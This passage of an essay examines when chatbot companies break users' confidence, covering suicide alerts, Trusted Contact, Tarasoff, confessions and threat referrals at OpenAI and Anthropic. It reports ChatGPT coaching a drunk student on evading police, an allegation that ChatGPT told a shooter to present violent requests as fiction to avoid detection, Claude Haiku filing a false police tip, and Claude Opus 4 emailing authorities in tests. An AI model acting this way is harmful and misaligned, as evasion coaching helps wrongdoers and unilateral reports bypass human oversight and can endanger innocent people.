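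The visit may lead to a forced stay in hospital. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues (2025) studied people in a Pennsylvania county whom doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalisation. Some doctors were much readier to hospitalise than others, and chance largely determined which doctor a person saw, so the study could compare similar people who were and weren't hospitalised. Among people whom only some doctors would have admitted, hospitalisation roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. This finding doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, but many users flagged by a chatbot would probably be borderline cases.

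Fear of being hospitalised also keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapists. The most common motive was fear of practical consequences, particularly involuntary hospitalisation.

Scale makes these problems worse for a chatbot company. If OpenAI called the emergency services for just 1% of the 1.2 million users a week in its estimate, it would make 12,000 calls a week. It made a little over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the whole third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). To call for help, OpenAI would also need to know where each user was, and whether calling the local emergency number would bring a nurse or an armed officer. Given these difficulties, as well as privacy, its reluctance seems right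 as a general rule, but it is harder to defend in the case of the man who has stopped replying.

### Alerting someone without consent

The argument for alerting a relative or the emergency services against a user's wishes has four premises:

1. The user is at serious risk of dying soon.
2. The company can recognise that risk reliably.
3. The alert will make the user safer.
4. Nothing that leaves the decision with the user would work as well.

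Suicide can't be undone, and the wish to die often passes. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of people treated in hospital after harming themselves and found that up to 2% died by suicide within a year, and more than 5% after nine years. Most people who survive a crisis therefore don't later die by suicide, and many may be glad that someone intervened. This is a powerful reason to act when danger is close, but it doesn't apply to the many people who have had suicidal thoughts for years and are in no immediate danger.

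Reliable recognition is a weaker point, because at the false-flag rates discussed earlier, most of a classifier's flags could be wrong. Even human reviewers see only the text and can't question the user as a helpline worker would. They can be more confident that someone wrote about a plan for tonight than about whether that person will act on it.

Whether an alert makes the user safer depends almost entirely on who receives it. A sister may save the user's life by coming round and staying the night, but an estranged husband may use the message against his wife in a custody dispute. A company that picks a recipient without asking the user has little idea whether that person will help or do harm, and the police are often the only people it can reach.

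Crisis line staff can often help people without overriding their wishes, even when suicide seems imminent. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the US crisis line, now 988, in which staff judged that the caller was at imminent risk of suicide. Staff got callers to help keep themselves safe in 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%. If trained people can win cooperation from about three-quarters of these callers, a chatbot should at least try before its maker overrides a user's wishes. Offering a live counsellor at that point would be far better than repeating a phone number.

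The argument therefore holds only in the few cases where a user has described an immediate plan, a trained reviewer believes it, offers of help have failed, and the company can tell someone who is likely to help. A company that acts in such cases should say so before users confide in it. Some users might then keep quiet, but the clients in Blanchard and Farber's study suggested that a clear explanation of what leads to hospitalisation would make it easier to be honest. Someone with a passing wish to be dead could see that mentioning it would not lead the company to call the police.

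### What advance consent changes

When the woman named her brother, she gave OpenAI permission to tell him about a crisis, so alerting him doesn't betray her confidence. She also told the company who would be kind about it, which it didn't know. A false alarm does less harm because her brother has agreed to the role and has been warned that notices may be wrong. Her consent doesn't make the software more accurate, though, and her brother may be asleep when an alert arrives.

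Consent given in advance can conflict with what someone wants during a crisis. Some psychiatric patients write instructions while well, asking for treatment even if they refuse it when ill. Trusted Contact is less binding, since users can remove the contact whenever they like, presumably even after ChatGPT warns them that it may alert that person. Locking the setting for a day might protect a few people who would otherwise remove their contact during a crisis. But it would probably also put people off enrolling, and low enrolment may already be the feature's biggest weakness. OpenAI could make the lock optional.

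A teenager's agreement to link accounts with a parent counts for less, because the parent may have insisted on it. It still helps if the teenager knows in advance what will trigger an alert and what the parent will see.

Users also need to know what their contact may do next. If a woman chose Trusted Contact because she was afraid of the police, they could still come to her home if the brother she named can't reach her and follows OpenAI's advice to call the emergency services. She should talk to him about that when she invites him.

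## Confessions of wrongdoing and threats to others

A company that alerts a suicidal user's brother is trying to protect the user. But if a user has hurt someone else or intends to, the person who needs protection is usually outside the conversation and unaware of it. Whether this justifies breaking the user's confidence depends largely on whether the harm is over.

Keeping quiet about a monthly theft or a planned attack can allow more harm, while a car dented years ago will not be damaged further. But a wrong that seems to be over can still be causing harm. If another man is in prison for a robbery that the user committed, keeping quiet leaves him there.

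### What priests, lawyers and therapists do

The table gives the usual rules. Those for lawyers and therapists are American and vary by state.

| | Past wrong | Continuing harm | Planned harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholic priest hearing confession | Must stay silent | Must stay silent | Must stay silent |
| Lawyer | Must stay silent | May usually speak to prevent death or serious injury | May usually speak to prevent death or serious injury |
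| Therapist | Normally stays silent | Must report suspected child abuse | In many states, must act to protect an identifiable victim |

Canon law forbids a priest to betray a penitent for any reason. He can still urge the penitent to go to the police, and can withhold absolution from someone who won't give up a planned crime. Many US states require clergy to report child abuse but exempt what they hear in confession. Washington State passed a law without that exemption in 2025, and a federal judge blocked the state from applying it to confession.

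Two Chicago lawyers kept a client's confession to murder secret for 26 years while another man served a sentence for the crime. They revealed it only after the client died, as he had agreed they could. Lawyers defend such strict confidentiality rules by arguing that nobody can get a proper defence without speaking freely to their lawyer.

Therapists have the least freedom to stay silent about future harm, and their work is the closest to what people ask of a chatbot counsellor.

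### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have found out who she was. Campus police detained the student at the psychologist's request, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

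In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, California's Supreme Court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

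The duty depends on three conditions. There must be a special relationship, which the court found between therapist and patient, because American law doesn't generally oblige people to stop somebody else's crime. The patient must pose a serious danger of violence, and there must be a foreseeable victim. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. California later put a version of the rule into statute, while the Texas Supreme Court declined in 1999 to adopt a duty to warn.

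A conversation with ChatGPT can easily contain a serious threat to an identifiable person, but a special relationship between the company and the user is harder to establish. A therapist has agreed to treat the patient and can question him at the next session, whereas a company that sells a general-purpose assistant has not agreed to do either. However, OpenAI can have trained staff review a user's messages and can close the account. A court might reasonably hold that a company takes on some responsibility once its staff have reviewed a threat, but companies could then reduce their liability by reviewing fewer threats.

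### Replying to a confession

Most confessions don't involve any danger, so the chatbot only needs to reply well. Someone who writes "I stole from my grandmother before she died" probably wants to be heard first, so a good chatbot would ask what happened and how long it has troubled them.

The reply shouldn't absolve the user. Only the person they wronged or, for a believer, God can forgive them, so a chatbot shouldn't write "you were young, let it go." It shouldn't condemn them either. Psychologists distinguish guilt, feeling bad about an act, from shame, feeling bad about oneself. June Tangney and colleagues (2014) studied 476 jail inmates and found that those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the year after release, while shame had mixed effects. Jail inmates are an unusual group, but the finding supports a reply that calls the theft wrong and treats the user as someone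 who can still do something about it.

The user may be able to repay the money to the grandmother's heirs, or tell the truth to a sister who took the blame. The chatbot should ask who would benefit from the truth, because some confessions mostly relieve the person making them. A man who tells his dying wife about an affair from thirty years ago may ease his guilt but hurt her. If the act was a crime, an apology or repayment can also be used as evidence, so the user should talk to a lawyer before making either. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly confess to things they never did, and helping them make amends would reinforce the compulsion.

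Myra Cheng and colleagues' study of sycophancy gives some idea of how assistants treat people who have behaved badly. It included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and used only those where readers had agreed that they were. The models sided with the poster about half the time. But those posters were asking whether they had done wrong and may have hoped to hear that they hadn't, whereas someone who feels guilty already believes they did. A better test would describe the same act with remorse, with indifference and with pride, and record whether the reply identifies the harm, excuses it or suggests a way to repair it.

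### The Missouri student

In 2025, a student at Missouri State University left a party drunk and damaged 17 cars in a university car park. About ten minutes later he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT, admitting what he had done and asking how likely the police were to catch him. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) quotes from the transcript. ChatGPT told him that smashing strangers' windscreens was serious, then moved on to "damage control". It advised him to tell nobody, stay away from the scene, and remember that he didn't have to explain himself if the police came.

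One way to separate legal caution from help with evasion is to ask whether the same advice would suit an innocent person. Anyone may decline to answer police questions, and innocent people sometimes have good reason to, so that advice was ordinary caution. Staying away from the scene is useful mainly to someone who was there. Telling nobody falls in between, because a defence lawyer would also advise it, to stop a client damaging his own case. But ChatGPT gave a different reason: "The less noise you make, the less likely anyone connects dots." It also told him he might escape detection if nobody identified him and no camera had a clear view.

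Much of the advice therefore did help him evade the police, though it was no more than a street-wise friend might have said. It was also poor legal advice. ChatGPT warned him that messages could become evidence, but he was confessing in his messages to ChatGPT. Police found the conversation after he let them search his phone, according to The Independent. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation and 200 hours of community service.

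The chatbot would have done better to tell him early on that the police might be able to read the chat and that he could tell a lawyer the same story in confidence. It would also have done better to decline to estimate his chances of getting away with it. Once he was sober, it could have brought up the owners of the 17 cars. A lawyer can often arrange payment for damage in a way that helps both the victims and the client, so legal caution needn't delay amends for long.

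### How the companies handle threats

ChatGPT didn't need to report the student, since the damage was done and nobody else was in danger. OpenAI's reporting process is for threats. Its April 2026 statement describes the process as a series of filters:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag messages or patterns of behaviour.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on.
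3. Investigators examine the small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm, and assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI says users don't have to mention a target, a means and a time before it will refer them to the police. Its rule is therefore broader than Tarasoff's in that it can cover a threat without an identifiable victim, but it may be narrower in that Tarasoff doesn't require a serious danger to be imminent. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's statement describes no way for outsiders to challenge a decision not to call the police.

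Anthropic has a similar rule for emergencies. As quoted in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), it covers "imminent physical harm or death" if providing the information quickly may avert it. Google's general policy, which is not specific to Gemini, lets the company disclose data when it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy gives bomb threats and school shootings as examples.

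These rules would probably lead to the same decision about a man who names his victim and the day of the attack, but they leave much more to staff judgment when a user dwells on violence for months without announcing a plan.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, for activity related to gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI closed it but didn't tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to the Canadian government that staff had not found the "credible and imminent planning" then required for a referral.

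The teenager opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed six more people and herself at a secondary school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and found the second account only after her name became public.

In the same letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June account if it were discovered now. She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened them before the attack. If so, the new criteria would have covered the account, but OpenAI evidently didn't apply them to old cases. A company that lowers its threshold for reporting should review the accounts it has recently banned for violence.

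Sam Altman apologised to the town in April. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that people affected by the shooting had filed more than 30 complaints in a federal court in San Francisco by December 2026. An amended complaint filed that month quotes the chats and alleges that ChatGPT helped the shooter prepare and advised her to present violent requests as fiction so that they would attract less attention. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI's threat specialists urged the company in June 2025 to tell the police, and that its leaders refused.

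If that is true, the reviewers identified the danger, and the failure came when executives decided what to do. The complaint suggests they had a motive not to make a referral, because it would have meant handing over chats in which ChatGPT was coaching the user. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing users' constitutional right to receive information. That defence seems stronger against the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than against the claims about what staff did not report.

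No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Local police had already visited the teenager's home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed guns. They might have combined OpenAI's information with what they knew and acted, or they might only have made another visit. But closing the account and doing nothing else was probably the worst option, because she learned that someone had noticed and could then be more careful.

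In the same case, US prosecutors have charged a human confidant, a woman in Washington State, with conspiracy. They allege that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave advice and agreed not to call the police. The charge rests on more than her silence, since friends don't usually have a legal duty to report a plan.

Other lawsuits are mainly about what ChatGPT contributed. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) describes a suit against OpenAI by the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, over advice the gunman allegedly received. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) covers a woman who alleges that the chatbot helped her former boyfriend write false psychological reports about her,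 which he sent to her family and clients.

### Two reports to the police in Florida

A few months after Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI made the opposite decision and reported a user to the FBI. The user, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, had begun telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and his messages grew into detailed threats to kill his former girlfriend and then himself. The FBI passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* relays the Palm Beach Post's account, in which a deputy said the messages showed rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts".

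A Florida man described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported it to the police, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. Officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had kept screenshots of threatening texts he had sent her from a series of disposable numbers. Deputies arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking. With the woman's agreement, the judge gave him eight years' probation and no felony conviction. His lawyer said he owned no guns and had been through a mental health episode.

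Nobody can say whether the man would have attacked the woman, but this is about as clear a case for reporting as a company is likely to get. He named a victim and a deadline, and his actions outside the chat matched what he wrote in it. OpenAI may not have known about the texts, but the police could check them against his messages.

The case of a Florida woman who wrote to Claude is less clear. On 26 September 2026 she allegedly typed that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and early the next morning she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them and told the police. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed this account. Deputies arrested the woman at home without incident. Dellinger's article dates the arrest to September,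 although most coverage appeared in October.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman who told the sheriff that she used Claude like a diary. Prosecutors don't ordinarily charge people for what they write in a diary. She faces up to 15 years in prison for making a written threat, and Florida's statute covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Her lawyers could argue that she was writing to a machine, and the prosecution could answer that Anthropic's staff were able to read what she wrote and did read it.

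Anthropic had good reason to treat a threat to attack a named place, followed by a claim to have bought a gun, as an emergency. But a report can lead to a visit that prevents an attack, a prosecution for what the user typed, or both, and the company controls neither outcome after making it. If the sheriff's deputies had found a frightened woman with no gun, taking her to a clinician might have protected everyone just as well as prosecuting her.

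### Whether the law should require reports

The US Stored Communications Act lets companies disclose messages in an emergency, but, as Van Dort explains, no US law requires them to report threats of violence. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether that requirement covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

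Supporters of a duty to report could argue as follows:

1. Some users tell chatbots about serious plans to hurt other people.
2. Companies can distinguish these plans from other violent talk.
3. Telling the police makes the harm less likely.
4. A company that knows about such a plan, and can easily pass it on, is obliged to do so.
5. The harm that reports prevent outweighs the harm they cause.

The cases of the Florida analyst and the Tumbler Ridge attacker are enough to establish the first premise, but the second is more doubtful. People write "I could kill him" about a brother who has annoyed them, and novelists plan murders for their books. Context usually settles such cases, but fiction can't be a complete exemption, given the allegation that ChatGPT taught a user to disguise her plans as fiction. Reviewers should look for signs that a story reflects a real plan, such as real names, real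 places or questions about the user's own weapons.

False flags are another problem for the second premise. Most suicide flags are wrong because suicidal crises are rare, and planned attacks are rarer still, so an even larger share of the flags for them will be wrong. Human review makes this manageable. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, which suggests that it reports very few of the people its software flags. A duty backed by fines would push companies to report doubtful cases too, because they would not be fined for a needless report.

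The third premise is plausible when the police can find the user or the victim. But in Tarasoff's case, the police spoke to the man and nobody warned Tarasoff. A chatbot company rarely has a victim's phone number, so its report is useful only if the police then warn the victim, as they did with the analyst's former girlfriend.

The fourth premise needs a substitute for a special relationship, and ease of rescue is probably the best candidate. Many people think a passer-by should call for help when a child is drowning, even though American law seldom requires it, because calling is easy and the child may otherwise die. A company whose staff have already read a credible threat is in much the same position. This supports a duty to pass on what staff know, but not a duty to search everyone's conversations for other threats.

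#### Users who fall silent

One objection to the fifth premise is that reporting will silence the people who most need to talk. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the analyst's case, compares this with the problem Tarasoff created for therapists. Patients who expect a call to the police may hide their violent impulses, and then nobody can help them resist.

Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have told their therapists less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, but it gives reason to doubt that a duty to warn necessarily saves lives.

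Whether reporting users who plan violence prevents more attacks depends partly on how many of them stop writing about their plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users are planning violence and that, without reporting, the chatbot talks 50 of them out of it. If the company does report, it catches 60% of those who still write about their plans, and the police stop a fifth of the people it catches. If all 1,000 kept writing, reporting would prevent 120 attacks in addition to those 50, or slightly fewer if some of the people caught had already changed their minds. Reporting would therefore prevent more attacks unless more than about 70% of the planners stopped writing about their plans.

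The example leaves out the much larger group of people who have violent thoughts but no plan. A new father who is terrified by a sudden image of hurting his baby is very unlikely to act on it, and he needs to be able to tell someone. If he believes that Claude reports violent thoughts, he may tell nobody. As with suicidal users, a clear explanation of what leads to a report would make people like him more likely to speak. A chatbot could give that explanation when a conversation turns towards violence, before the user says more than they meant to.

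#### Who checks the company

OpenAI and Anthropic currently write their own criteria, apply them in private and decide what to publish. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since a report may reveal what their own chatbot wrote. The records that reached the sheriff in the analyst's case contained only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as a wish to disclose as little as possible, but the police couldn't tell from those records whether the chatbot had calmed him down or egged him on.

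Van Dort proposes a model based on US child protection law, which requires companies that learn of child sexual exploitation material to report it to a national clearing house. The clearing house forwards reports to the police, and large companies that fail to report face fines of up to $850,000. Under Van Dort's model, companies would send conversations flagged for threats to a tip line, and independent experts would decide which ones the police should see.

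This would take the decision away from executives with something to hide, but it would send many more private conversations outside the company, including those of people who were only venting. The child protection clearing house received more than 20 million reports in 2024, far more than investigators can follow up. It would probably work better if companies reported only threats that their own trained reviewers found credible, included the chatbot's replies, and let an outside auditor inspect a sample of the cases they decided not to report. The auditor matters most, because an outsider who had read the June 2025 file could have asked why nobody rang the police.

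### A theft, an abused child and a former partner

The argument's conclusion depends on what the user discloses. Suppose a woman tells Gemini that she stole £2,000 from an employer ten years ago. Reporting her could lead to punishment but wouldn't prevent anything, so the third premise is false in her case. The company should keep her secret unless a court orders otherwise, and the chatbot should help her think about repaying the money.

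Suppose instead that a man tells ChatGPT he beats his stepson when he drinks. He hasn't announced a plan, so a rule about imminent threats may not seem to apply, but the boy is likely to be hurt again soon. A therapist who heard this would have to report it. The US reporting duty for online companies covers sexual exploitation, so it wouldn't normally apply to a written admission of beatings. This looks like a gap in the law. If a reviewer finds the admission credible, the company should tell a child protection agency, which can visit the family and respond in ways other than arrest.

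The boy himself might confide in a chatbot. He needs it to treat what he says as true, ask whether he is safe tonight and help him reach a teacher or a children's helpline. It mustn't promise to keep his secret, and the company mustn't send an automatic alert to the man who hits him.

The case for reporting is strongest when a man writes that he will kill his former partner on Friday. His message gives the victim, the time and the intention, the three facts that make a threat credible to an outsider, and she may not know about it. The chatbot should still try to calm him, ask whether he has a weapon, and urge him to keep away from it and from her. But this doesn't replace a report, because he can close the app at any time.

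### When a model contacts the police itself

OpenAI's staff reviewed the analyst's messages and the company reported him, although Berrien's headline credits ChatGPT with the report. A model that can send emails or fill in web forms could in principle contact the police without anyone at the company knowing.

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed that October that this was one of a number of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The incident shows that a model can send police false information and that its maker may take weeks to notice, though it doesn't show how Claude would treat a user's confession. If the tip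 had named a real person, officers might have gone to that person's home.

In tests, models have also tried to report people. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that when researchers gave Claude Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes emailed the authorities or the press. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic now tells the model to more or less rule out reporting people to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet.

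That restriction seems right, because a model sees one side of a story and often can't tell a test or a novel from a real plan. It may also be running in thousands of conversations at once, so one recurring error could produce thousands of false reports. A human reviewer makes mistakes too, but can look at the rest of the account, ask a colleague and be held accountable for the decision. The model can still flag a threat for that reviewer and tell the user that it can't keep the conversation secret.
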